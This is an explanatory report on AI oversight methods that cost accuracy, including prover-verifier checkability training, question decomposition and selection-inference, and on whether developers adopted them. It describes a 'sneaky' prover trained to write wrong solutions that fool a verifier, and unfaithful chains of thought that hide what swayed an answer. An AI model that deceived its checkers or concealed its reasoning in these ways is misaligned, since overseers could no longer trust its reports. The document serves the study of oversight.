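# What Became of Oversight Methods That Cost Accuracy: The Adoption Record at Frontier AI Developers

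## What an accuracy-costly oversight method is, and what counts as adoption

An oversight method is a way of training or running an AI model so that people, or weaker models, can judge whether its work is correct and acceptable. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published several such methods with evidence, or at least an argument, that a model using them would do somewhat worse at its task than one trained or prompted only for correct answers. It is harder to tell whether the developers then used these methods in the models they sell, because companies publish only part of how they train them.

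### How developers train a language model

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers feed a neural network an enormous amount of text and adjust its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The resulting base model can continue a text in almost any style but is awkward to use as an assistant.

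Post-training turns the base model into a product, and much of it is reinforcement learning. The model produces an attempt, a person or a program scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For conversation, this score, called the reward, usually comes from human preferences between answers. For mathematics and code, it can come from an automatic check, such as comparing the final number with a known answer.

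Developers now also use reinforcement learning to get models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Asked how many minutes are between 9:40 and 11:15, a model might first write that 9:40 to 10:40 is 60 minutes and 10:40 to 11:15 is 35, and then answer 95. Developers train for this mainly because it improves performance on hard problems, but it also gives overseers something to read. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) starts from the problem that the stated reasoning may differ from the process that actually produced the answer. Reasoning is called faithful when the two match.

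Rewarding a model's final answer has very different effects from rewarding each step. Suppose a model solves an algebra problem in ten lines. Under outcome-based reinforcement learning, the grader looks only at the final answer. If that is right, training reinforces all ten lines, even if line four contains an error that a second error in line seven cancels. Under process supervision, a grader scores each line, so line four gets a low score even though the final answer is right.

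Outcome rewards are easy to compute when a program can check the answer, whereas step scores need a person or a model able to judge every step. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe step-wise human supervision as expensive and use only final answers as ground truth in their own training. But a reward for the final answer alone doesn't depend on whether anyone can follow the work. Scoring the steps doesn't remove every problem with outcome rewards either. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) explains that ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward plus the rewards expected from later steps, so an early step that sets up an undeserved reward later is still reinforced.

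### Accuracy cost, and the other things a safer model can cost

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains two copies of a model and tests each on 100 problems. The first copy, trained purely for correct answers, solves 90. The second, trained so that a weaker model can check its work, solves 82. The oversight method is accuracy-costly because it lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points. The same result can be reported as a 9% loss in problems solved or an 80% rise in errors (from 10 to 18), so it matters which figure a paper gives.

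A method's loss of accuracy is measured against what the developer could have had by training for correctness alone, not against the model before training. If both copies started from a model that solved 60 problems, the checkable copy has gained 22 points in training but still counts as losing 8. For models trained to write checkable solutions, this loss is called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines it as accuracy lost against a baseline trained only to maximise correctness.

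The figure also omits any benefit gained in exchange for the 8 points. If the checker catches most of the 18 wrong answers, while the other copy's 10 wrong answers go unnoticed, the less accurate model may well be the better one to rely on. How often that happens depends on the checker, and raw accuracy doesn't measure it.

Accuracy cost is one kind of alignment tax, the usual term for any extra cost of making the safer version of a system. Jan Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written while he was at OpenAI, separated three of them:

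- A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with an unaligned baseline. Accuracy cost falls under this heading.
- A development tax is the effort and money that go into alignment, including researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one.

Leike's examples come mostly from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Its training lowered scores on some question-answering and translation benchmarks, and mixing pretraining data back in removed most of the loss. He guessed, in what he described as a rough estimate, that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing the underlying GPT-3. The whole process took about nine months for GPT-3 and about three for a later model, when the code and data already existed. He also noted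 that alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores, which makes the performance tax negative.

Paying mathematicians to score every line of every solution might cost a great deal of money without reducing a model's accuracy. A record of which methods developers adopted therefore has to separate the loss of accuracy from the money, time and labor a method requires, since a company may drop a method for being slow or laborious even if it would have tolerated the published loss of accuracy.

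Leike proposed converting performance taxes into money by measuring how much extra computing the safer model needs, at the time of use, to match the baseline's performance. If it must always produce two attempts and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs the best of four attempts on a tenth of tasks, he puts the tax at 40%, though counting only the three extra attempts gives 30%. The conversion works only where more attempts recover the lost performance and something can pick out the best one, so an 8-point loss might be easy to recover on one task and impossible to recover on another.

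Leike also predicted that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers can easily switch to a rival's model. A weaker model is worth less to customers even when it has no rivals, so the argument does not depend on competition. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with more conservative safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption. He called this only a correlation, as the products differed in other ways. He made an exception for AI systems that do alignment research inside a company. Because their output does not compete in a market, he thought a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable, depending on how much work they had to do.

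### The four methods

Checkability training, which Kirchner and colleagues published at OpenAI in 2024, trains a model to write solutions that a smaller verifier model can correctly accept or reject. Question decomposition, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested at Anthropic in 2023, has a model split a question into subquestions, answer them, and combine the answers. In one version, the model answers each subquestion in a separate context. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, DeepMind, 2022) describes a question-answering system that is faithful by construction, because its answer can come only from the steps it states. MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), a 2025 Google DeepMind method, trains each step only on its immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of its value.

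The evidence that these methods reduce accuracy is uneven. It is clearest for checkability training and for decomposition with separate contexts, where researchers measured a drop in accuracy against a natural alternative. The evidence is mixed for Creswell and Shanahan's system, which beat most of the same-size baselines they tried but lost to one of them on one test. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA may reduce performance, partly on the theoretical ground that an agent restricted to plans whose value its overseer can recognize will miss some good ones.

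### A scale for adoption

Production use means use in training or running a model that the developer has released or relies on internally. An experiment on a company's own model does not count, even when the model is a version of a commercial one. This report sorts cases into five levels of adoption.

| Level | Evidence that places a method there |
|---|---|
| Paper only | Published experiments, plus a positive reason to think use stopped there: a developer's statement that it does not use the method, or a training account detailed enough that the method would appear in it |
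| Used in altered form | A developer's account of production training or operation that includes a recognisable part of the method but changes or drops the rest |
| Production use documented | A developer's own document, or a named employee's public statement, tying the method to a particular released or internal model |
| Used and later weakened | Dated evidence of use, followed by later evidence of exceptions, narrower scope, lapses or abandonment |
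| Unknown | Published experiments and no informative evidence either way |

Unlike "unknown", "paper only" requires some evidence that the method is not in use. Each placement applies to one developer at one date, so a method may stay "unknown" at the company that invented it while a competitor documents a version of it.

The category "used in altered form" requires the most judgment. For example, a developer might reward its model for tidy, readable solutions but never test whether a weaker checker can catch the wrong ones. This resembles checkability training and may have grown out of it, or the developer may just have wanted text that customers like. Judging such a case means asking whether the altered version still helps an overseer find errors and whether it still lowers accuracy. If it does neither, its adoption is weak evidence that developers will accept lower accuracy in exchange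 for oversight.

The same scale applies to a practice outside the four, the rule against supervising the chain of thought. The sacrifice this rule requires is called the monitorability tax.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments are the only good source on how much accuracy a method loses, because researchers can change the method while holding the model and the tasks fixed. But each experiment measures the loss in only one setting. Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school mathematics, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues used 1,200 multiple-choice questions. Creswell and Shanahan used models with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which are small by current standards. A loss of a few points in these settings could shrink or grow on a frontier model doing a day of programming. Papers are also poor evidence of whether a method is in use, unless they address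 the question, as Farquhar and colleagues do when they advise against training today's systems with MONA.

Training reports, the technical papers in which developers describe how they built a model, are the best evidence that a developer used a method. But they are selective, because each company decides which stages to describe, in how much detail, and sometimes whether to publish a report at all. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* records that Meta released no technical report for its flagship model Llama 4, and that Google published its Gemini 2.5 report significantly late.

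AI developers generally disclose little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found an average of about 40, down from 58 the year before. The drop is hard to interpret because the team had changed the indicators and added companies, but the finding that scores are low is more reliable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are all in a middle group that averages 36. Two of the indicators bear directly on oversight methods. They cover whether a developer discloses all stages of model development and whether it clearly describes the learning objective, or the nature of the update, for each stage. A company could satisfy both in terms too general to reveal whether, for example, a weaker model's verdict formed part of the reward.

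System cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's safety when they release it, tend to cover test results in much more detail than training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports evaluations of jailbreaks, prompt injection and the monitoring of chains of thought, among other things. Its section on data and training has one short paragraph on filtering data and another on how OpenAI's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought. In the overview, OpenAI credits better alignment partly to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning" but does not explain there what changed. The changes could include a penalty for exceeding permissions, a score for how easily a checker can follow the work, or something else. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* gives quantities of data, such as more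 than a million hours of audio, but these don't show what the training rewarded.

A developer's silence about a method is stronger evidence that it doesn't use the method if it would probably have mentioned using it. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a company uses some method. If a company that used it would mention it in only one system card out of ten, a card with no mention should lower the estimate to about 47%. If the company would mention it nine times out of ten, the same silence should lower the estimate to about 9%. A two-paragraph account of training is much closer to the first case, while a technical report that lists its reward terms one by one is closer to the second.

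In interviews, posts and talks, staff sometimes give the reasons for a company's decisions, which formal documents rarely do. These statements can be incomplete or biased, since an employee may know only one team's work, may have invented the method under discussion, or may be defending a decision already made. They may also be too general to show what a company did. Leike was well placed to explain why companies would avoid costly methods, but his post gives only a general argument and does not report that any company rejected a particular method for those reasons.

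Internal use is the hardest to observe. *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies the systems companies run internally as an area where outsiders know especially little, though it accepts that some secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets. Leike also expected large performance taxes to be most tolerable in internal use. If developers do accept large accuracy losses for oversight, public documents may therefore not show it.

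## Experiments on training models to give checkable solutions

When reinforcement learning rewards a model only for right answers, the model can get better at mathematics while its written solutions get worse. Kirchner and colleagues saw this when they trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems, using a program that checked only the final number. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer because the model began solving each question in several ways. Late in training, the text became largely unintelligible even though the answers were still correct.

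With checkability training, they tried to get the accuracy while keeping the working readable. They got part of the accuracy and called the shortfall a legibility tax. The term adapts vocabulary from Jan Leike, one of the paper's six authors, but the post the paper cites for it, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, covers performance taxes in general and never mentions legibility.

### What the training aims for

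The method builds on the prover–verifier game, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A prover writes a solution, and a weaker verifier, which may be unable to solve the problem itself, estimates whether the solution is correct. Kirchner and colleagues call a prover checkable if it meets two conditions:

- Completeness: the prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write, including a prover that is trying to fool it.

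Without the second condition, a verifier that accepted everything would pass. This is why the training needs an adversary.

Nothing in these definitions requires a loss of accuracy, and completeness requires the prover to be right every time. The paper proves that if the prover could be any function from problems to solutions, perfect checkability would be equivalent to an equilibrium of a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover then makes its best response. Real networks only approximate this, so the legibility tax is an empirical finding about particular training runs and could in principle shrink with better training.

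### A training round, step by step

The prover and the verifier were both models from the GPT-4 family with a small amount of extra training on mathematical text, including human-written derivations. In the main run, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The team took a public set of grade-school questions, added 100,000 synthetic ones from ChatGPT, and split the combined set in half so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same problem.

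A typical question gives Aliya's age as 3, makes Shawna three times as old as Aliya and Shawna's father five times as old as Shawna, and asks for the father's age (45). One round of training goes like this:

1. The verifier learns to predict correctness. It scores right and wrong solutions to the same problem, and training pushes the right one's score above the wrong one's.
2. The prover trains in two roles, which a prompt assigns at random. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
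3. The round stops when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as well as the helpful prover's right ones. Samples from this prover then join the verifier's training data, both models go back to their original weights, and the next round begins.

In symbols, write $V(x,z)$ for the verifier's score for solution $z$ to problem $x$, with $z^{+}$ a correct solution and $z^{-}$ a wrong one. The verifier's training minimises

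$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(V(x,z^{+})-V(x,z^{-})\big)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(x,z)^{2}\big]$$

where $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability and the second term keeps scores centred on zero.

Each round's deceptive answers are used to train the next verifier, so deceptions that worked earlier stop working. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a short companion to the paper, shows this change in the sneaky answers to the question about Shawna's father. In round 1, the prover wrote that five times nine is 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, got 15 for Shawna's age, and correctly calculated from that figure that her father was 75. The later error is harder to notice because the arithmetic is correct and the prover has instead misread the question.

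### The reward and what it favours

The prover's reward starts from the verifier's score minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. Call this $V'$. A solution fits the helpful role if it is right and the sneaky role if it is wrong. The reward is then

$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0\end{cases}$$

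Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions, which the verifier scores at 2, 1, 0 and −1. Subtracting the average of 0.5 gives $V'$ values of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. If only the first and third solutions are correct, the rewards are, in order, 1.5, −0.5, −1 and −1. The correct third solution earns less than the incorrect second one because it was less persuasive to the verifier.

Kirchner and colleagues deliberately put convincingness ahead of correctness because this helped the training converge. They also tried a reward that put correctness first, giving the verifier's raw score to any solution that fitted its prover's role and −2 to everything else. The same four solutions would then earn 2, −2, 0 and −2. Under that rule the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool, perhaps because the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles that a verifier could tell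 apart without checking the mathematics. The team ran no human tests on this version. The accuracy loss they report therefore comes from a reward that sometimes penalises a correct answer more than a wrong one, and a better-tuned version of the correctness-first reward might have lost less.

The verifier's size also affected the results. Training went similarly with verifiers that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover was accurate, but its solutions were again hard to follow. The researchers suspect that a very small verifier cannot check the solutions, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. They could not rule out poor settings as the cause. A developer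 using the method would have to find the workable range again for each new model.

Within that range, the verifiers did become harder to deceive. The team trained new provers solely to deceive them, and these generally needed more training to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no new prover succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier from any round after the first.

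### How much accuracy the model gave up

The paper plots accuracy as curves. Kim and Lee put accuracy at about 60% for the checkable model and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. OpenAI says checkability training improved accuracy half as much as correctness-only training did. Together, these figures imply that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

| Model | Problems solved | How well people judged its solutions |
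|---|---|---|
| Starting model | About 40% (implied) | Reliably |
| Trained only for correctness | About 80% | Nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions |
| Checkability training | About 60% | About as well as for the starting model |

The checkable model gained 20 points, about half of the 40 available. It solved a quarter fewer problems than the correctness-only model and made twice as many mistakes. Leike had guessed that even a 10% loss in performance might be prohibitive.

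Such a loss is hard to convert into extra computing here, as Leike suggests doing. The team tested using the trained verifier to pick the best of several attempts, but only on sets of solutions they had balanced to be half right and half wrong. The test therefore measures how well the verifier chooses, not how many attempts the checkable model would need to reach 80%.

### What the human judges could and could not catch

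In the main human study, 75 contractors judged solutions. They had 45 seconds for each solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. They worked for at most four hours and got no feedback on their accuracy. The team collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. Each contractor saw a balance of right and wrong solutions, so a model could not look more legible just by being right more often.

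As the correctness-only model trained, the contractors became slower and less accurate at judging its work. The drop was largest on questions the model could not reliably solve, where a check is most useful. Checkability training produced the opposite trend, and by the end people judged the solutions about as accurately as they had judged the starting model's. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training against a small language model carried over to people at all.

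The results have two limitations. First, Kirchner and colleagues left out problems on which all of a model's sampled solutions were right or all were wrong, roughly a third of the problems in each round, so the results describe problems of middling difficulty for the model. Second, the wrong solutions in the main study were the helpful prover's honest mistakes. Deliberately deceptive solutions appeared only in a pilot with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have improved with practice or grown tired. The contractors caught a fairly high share of the deceptive solutions, but the share fell as training went on. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed. If its result holds, the procedure makes honest solutions easier to check but also produces a model that is better at deceiving people. The researchers suggest using that model to supply subtle errors for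 training AI critics.

The checkable 60% model is the better choice only when people check its answers carefully and an undetected error does much more harm than an unanswered question. Someone who accepts every answer from the 80% model accepts 20 wrong answers in 100. With the 60% model, they would have to catch half of the 40 wrong answers to accept as few, and they would still have fewer right ones.

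### What the researchers proposed, and the limits they named

Kirchner and colleagues present training against small verifiers as a practical way to make large models' work legible to people, and as a possible way to supervise systems more capable than their overseers. OpenAI adds that the method reduces the need for people to demonstrate or judge legibility, and calls closing the gap between legible and capable models an important goal for alignment research. OpenAI does not commit in either document to using the method in a product.

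According to the paper, the method needs problems with known answers, which rules out much of what people want from an AI model unless legibility learned on checkable problems carries over to other tasks. The team could not test whether it does because they trained on a single dataset. The method also needs conclusions that can be justified in words, and people recognise faces, for example, without being able to explain how. The dataset was easy, its solutions were fairly standard, and the team did not tune every setting thoroughly.

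The researchers say they may have overestimated the tax, because the verifier judged the same text in which the prover solved the problem, so pressure to write clearly also affected the prover's reasoning. They suggest that one model could reason freely while a second turned the result into a readable proof. They also preferred this approach for safety, since training a model's chain of thought directly might teach it to hide its intentions. The later rule against supervising the chain of thought reflects the same concern.

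The comparison also depends on when training stops. An earlier version of the correctness-only model would have been less accurate but easier to read, and the researchers knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point. Some of the gap between 60% and 80% may be accuracy lost to legibility at any stage of training, and some may come from comparing the checkable model with a correctness-only model trained to an extreme.

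### A second measurement, and a translator

Kim and Lee, at the South Korean university KAIST, repeated the experiment on a much smaller scale. Their prover was Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and their verifier was Qwen2-1.5B, with 1.5 billion. On 1,024 test problems, the starting model solved 9.6%, a version trained only for correctness solved 57.0%, and a version trained with the prover–verifier game solved 22.3%. The game-trained version therefore scored about 35 points below the correctness-only version and lost roughly 73% of the gain from correctness training, compared with about half in OpenAI's experiment.

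The two figures aren't directly comparable. Kim and Lee found training too slow, so they gave the sneaky prover the correct answer and rescaled the verifier's scores. They also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, verifier loss and prompts, and they stopped in the fourth round when the sneaky prover failed to catch up. The rerun makes it more likely that the tax is real, since it appeared again when another team used other models. But its size evidently depends a great deal on the set-up.

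Their main contribution was to build the two-model arrangement that Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. They trained a solver for correctness and froze it, then trained a separate translator to rewrite its solutions to convince the verifier without changing the answers. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and the combined system solved 56.9% of the problems, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared.

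It is less clear that the translations were checkable. Kim and Lee ran no human tests. They relied on the verifier's behaviour and on reading samples, which they found shorter and better structured in later rounds. In the example they print, the final translation omits a step that a checkable solution should include. The problem says that a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and asks for the total. The final translation works out 42 and 126, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation has the same two steps but gives 126. A reader has to do the addition to tell which answer is right.

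With a translator, the overseer reads text that shows whether an answer can be justified but need not match the reasoning that produced it. Such text may be enough for arithmetic, but it would be less useful to an overseer who wanted to know why a model had chosen a particular action.

### Cost at today's scale

More recent evidence comes from models that nobody trained to be checkable. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, 2026) collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. They gave two small models progressively longer portions of the reasoning on problems that all 12 models had answered correctly, and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer. If accuracy trades off against legibility, the most accurate models' reasoning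 should help the small models least.

They found a weak tendency for more accurate models to write reasoning that was less useful to the small models, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but came 11th out of 12 for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the four most accurate models, solved 70% and came first for usefulness. Ranking the 12 models by their overall averages gives a correlation of only about −0.17. A model can evidently be highly accurate and still write reasoning that weaker models can use.

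The differences between models mattered for checking. Small monitors had to spot wrong solutions to mathematics problems that most of the 12 models had failed. On a measure that combines missed errors with false alarms, they scored 0.47 out of 1 on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and 0.80 on Kimi's. On the science questions, usefulness did not predict how well monitors did once Roytburg and colleagues allowed for length, probably because the monitors lacked the facts they needed. The study had no human judges, and it left out the leading commercial models because their developers release only summaries of their reasoning. It also cannot measure a legibility tax, which would require training the same model with and without an incentive to be checkable. Roytburg and colleagues ask whether the trade-off is inevitable or reflects too little optimisation.

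Neither 20 points nor 35 is a sensible estimate of how much accuracy a current frontier model would lose. Such a model has almost no room to lose accuracy on grade-school word problems, so rerunning the 2024 experiment on them would probably show a tiny, uninformative loss. Harder problems might bring a larger loss, because their solutions are longer and a small verifier may be unable to follow them. But current reasoning models already think at length before writing an answer, so a developer could reward checkability in the answer alone and leave the reasoning unconstrained. That would remove the cause that Kirchner and colleagues thought had inflated their figure. Kim and Lee likewise suspect that the lack of reasoning before the proof was a main cause of the loss, and they list adding it as something to try.

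Even if the method stopped reducing accuracy, it would take more work than ordinary training. Each round trains a new verifier and a new prover from the original weights. Kim and Lee trained their translator over eight rounds, and it then has to write a second text for every answer the system gives.

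## Experiments on question decomposition and reasoning that is faithful by construction

A single model can write a chain of thought that did not produce its answer, much as the KAIST translator justified answers it had not worked out. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a solution to a grade-school problem in which the final answer, 0, appears nowhere in the reasoning.

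*Correlation or Causation* (2025) distinguishes two ways a model's reasoning can relate to its answer. In a causal chain, the question leads to the reasoning, which leads to the answer. In a common-cause structure, a hidden belief, in effect an answer already chosen, shapes both the reasoning and the final answer. Real models mix the two because they can draw on both the question and the reasoning when writing the answer.

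*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how those factors led to the decision. A faithful explanation can therefore omit factors that were not causally important, and its reasoning can be wrong, provided the model actually reasoned that way.

### One question, three methods

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tried to make a model's reasoning more faithful by changing only the prompt. The model was built on the same base model as Claude 1.3, which Anthropic released in 2023. They gave it 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets: HotpotQA and StrategyQA, whose questions combine several facts; OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science; and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

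One question asks whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. The three methods handle it as follows:

- **Ordinary chain of thought.** The model reads the question and reasons in free text. It might write that The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004, so the answer is yes.
- **Chain-of-thought decomposition.** In one pass, the model asks itself when The Shins formed, answers 1996, asks when Paramore formed, and answers 2004. It then answers the original question.
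- **Factored decomposition.** The model first writes only the subquestions. It then answers each one in a fresh context that contains neither the original question nor the other subquestion. Finally, it sees the original question again, together with the two dates, and chooses yes or no. If a subquestion depends on an earlier answer, the model fills that answer in and repeats the process.

The separate contexts matter when the original question contains something that could sway the model. Suppose the user adds that they think the answer is no. A model working in one context could falsely state that The Shins formed in 2005, supporting the user's guess without mentioning it. If the model sees only "When was the band The Shins formed?", the user's guess can't influence its answer. Some risk remains, because the model still sees the full question when it writes the subquestions and when it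 picks the final answer.

### How the team tested faithfulness

Nobody can observe a model's actual reasoning directly, so the team looked for signs that the model had ignored its stated reasoning or used something that reasoning left out. They took two of their three tests from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), another Anthropic paper.

- **Truncation.** The team cuts the reasoning off after each step and asks for an answer. If the model already gives its final answer after the opening lines, the rest probably had little effect. A higher score means that the model needed more of its reasoning.
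- **Corruption.** The model, working in a separate context, adds a mistake to one step and rewrites everything after it. The team swaps this version in and records how often the final answer changes.
- **Biased context.** The team adds something that might sway the model and measures the change in accuracy. In one version, every worked example in the prompt has A as its correct answer. In the other, the user suggests a wrong answer. The reasoning samples the team read almost never mentioned these influences, so a fall in accuracy points to an unstated one.

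| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Points lost against chain of thought | – | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| Sensitivity to truncated reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by corrupted reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy in biased contexts (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

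Factored decomposition made about 30% more errors than ordinary chain of thought (18.2 per 100 questions instead of 14.0). The model scored 79.7% when it saw worked examples but wrote no reasoning, so chain of thought added 6.3 points, and factored decomposition lost two-thirds of that gain. With 1,200 questions, chance is unlikely to explain a 4.2-point gap but could easily explain a 0.4-point one. The loss was similar on all four sets, between 3.4 and 5.3 points.

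### What the model gained for 4.2 points

On the corruption test, factored decomposition raised the share of changed answers from 9.6% to 33.6%. Decomposition in one context achieved most of that increase with almost no loss of accuracy, but it barely differed from chain of thought on truncation and did worse in biased contexts. Radhakrishnan and colleagues rank it as more faithful overall after rescaling and averaging the three test results. They make no claim about which test matters most, and a reader who cares mainly about hidden bias would rank it below ordinary chain of thought.

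The biased-context averages also combine two different results. Making A the answer to every example had little effect on any of the three reasoning methods, and factored decomposition gained 2.1 points, which the team attributed to noise. A user's wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 16.6 points without written reasoning, 21.3 with chain of thought and 29.1 with decomposition in one context, so reasoning in a single context made the model easier to sway. With factored decomposition, which uses separate contexts, accuracy fell by 9.2 points, less than half the drop with chain of thought.

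Researchers disagree about whether an unmentioned influence proves that reasoning is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. One check takes answers that the biased-context test had marked as unfaithful and replaces each whole chain with three dots to see whether the answer changes. If it does, the chain influenced the answer even though it left out the hint. An overseer who wanted to know about the hint would still lack important information.

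The corruption scores also need careful interpretation, because even perfectly faithful reasoning would score below 100%. If the inserted mistake moves The Shins' founding from 1996 to 1998, for example, the right answer is still yes. An unchanged answer can also mean that the model noticed the mistake and fixed it without saying so. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for the faithfulness of reasoning, calls these silent corrections. They make the stated reasoning less faithful but improve accuracy. A method that ties the answer more closely to the written steps will probably prevent some of them, so part of the 4.2-point loss may come from the increased faithfulness itself.

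Another cause was that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, then repeated them after getting no answer. Sometimes the subanswers also supported more than one of the answer choices. Training might fix much of this, but the team used only prompts and was unsure how the trade-off would change if a developer trained a model to decompose questions.

Factored decomposition also takes more computation and more preparation. The Shins question needs at least five calls to the model: one to write the subquestions, two to answer them, one to decide that no more are needed, and one to choose the final answer. Ordinary chain of thought needs two. The team built its prompt from 14 worked questions, which it revised repeatedly to fix failures. It chose HotpotQA and StrategyQA partly because their questions split up well, so the accuracy loss could be larger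 on tasks that are harder to split.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not test whether more faithful reasoning helps anyone catch a misbehaving model, and they list that question as open.

### Selection–inference

Factored decomposition makes it harder for a model to bypass its stated reasoning. DeepMind researchers tried to design a system with no bypass. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, start with a question $q$ and a context $C_0$, a list of statements containing everything needed to answer it. Each step $t$ has three parts:

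1. A selection module sees the question and the context and picks a few statements, $s_t$. It scores the statements already in the context and takes the likeliest, so it cannot write its own. When the researchers let it write freely, it often made up facts.
2. An inference module sees only $s_t$, without the question, and writes a new statement $f_t$ that should follow from it.
3. The system adds the new statement to the context, so that $C_{t+1}=C_t\cup\{f_t\}$.

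After a fixed number of steps, the last inference becomes the answer. In one example, the question is what Emily is afraid of, and the context states that she is a cat and that cats are afraid of wolves, along with facts about sheep and mice. The selection module picks the two relevant statements, and the inference module, which is not given the question, concludes that Emily is afraid of wolves.

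Selection–inference raised accuracy on ten logic tasks. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 58.75% with selection–inference and 41.32% with chain of thought. A model 40 times larger reached 44.03% with chain of thought. The smaller model scored only 2.94% when answering directly, but that test required the exact expected wording. It scored 57.31% when it could choose from a list of answers, which is easier.

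The advantage shrank on problems that needed more deductive steps. On those problems, Creswell and colleagues also told the system how many steps to take, based on the known length of the proof, which someone with a new problem would rarely have.

Creswell and Shanahan's follow-up removed this aid by adding a halter, a model that judges whether the latest inference is enough to answer the question. They also trained the modules on worked proofs and added a search that builds several chains at once and keeps the most promising. Their most useful baseline for measuring any loss of accuracy is a same-size model that sees the question, writes the whole proof in one pass, and then uses the same halter.

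| Test | One-pass proof | Selection–inference | One-pass proof with search | Selection–inference with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 79.9% | 78.3% | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| School science, relevant facts only | 78.5% | 72.4% | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| School science, with irrelevant facts added | 60.3% | 55.9% | 76.2% | 72.9% |

Without search, the constrained system lost 1.6 to 6.1 points. With search, it gained points on two tests and lost 3.3 on the third. Extra computing therefore made up for most of the loss, similar to Leike's proposal to measure a performance tax by the computing needed to offset it. However, search also improved the one-pass model.

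The constraint also worked as intended. On the science problems with irrelevant facts, the one-pass model with search made up facts in 40% of cases, while selection–inference never did. In another test, the researchers replaced the context with facts from a different problem, so a correct answer should have been nearly impossible except by luck. Selection–inference without search was right 9.4% of the time. A model that wrote a proof and then an answer was still right 30.0% of the time, so much of its apparent reasoning was evidently unnecessary.

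The method's narrow scope is a larger drawback. Someone has to supply a context that contains the necessary facts, and the trained version needs a dataset of step-by-step proofs, but few of the questions people ask an AI model come with either.

### Letting a solver compute the answer

In a method from Lyu and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, the language model translates a question into a program, with English comments that break the problem into parts. A deterministic solver, which always gives the same output for the same program, then runs it, so the model does not do the final calculation. If a car park has 3 cars and 2 more arrive, the model writes a few lines of Python that define both numbers and add them, and the Python interpreter returns 5.

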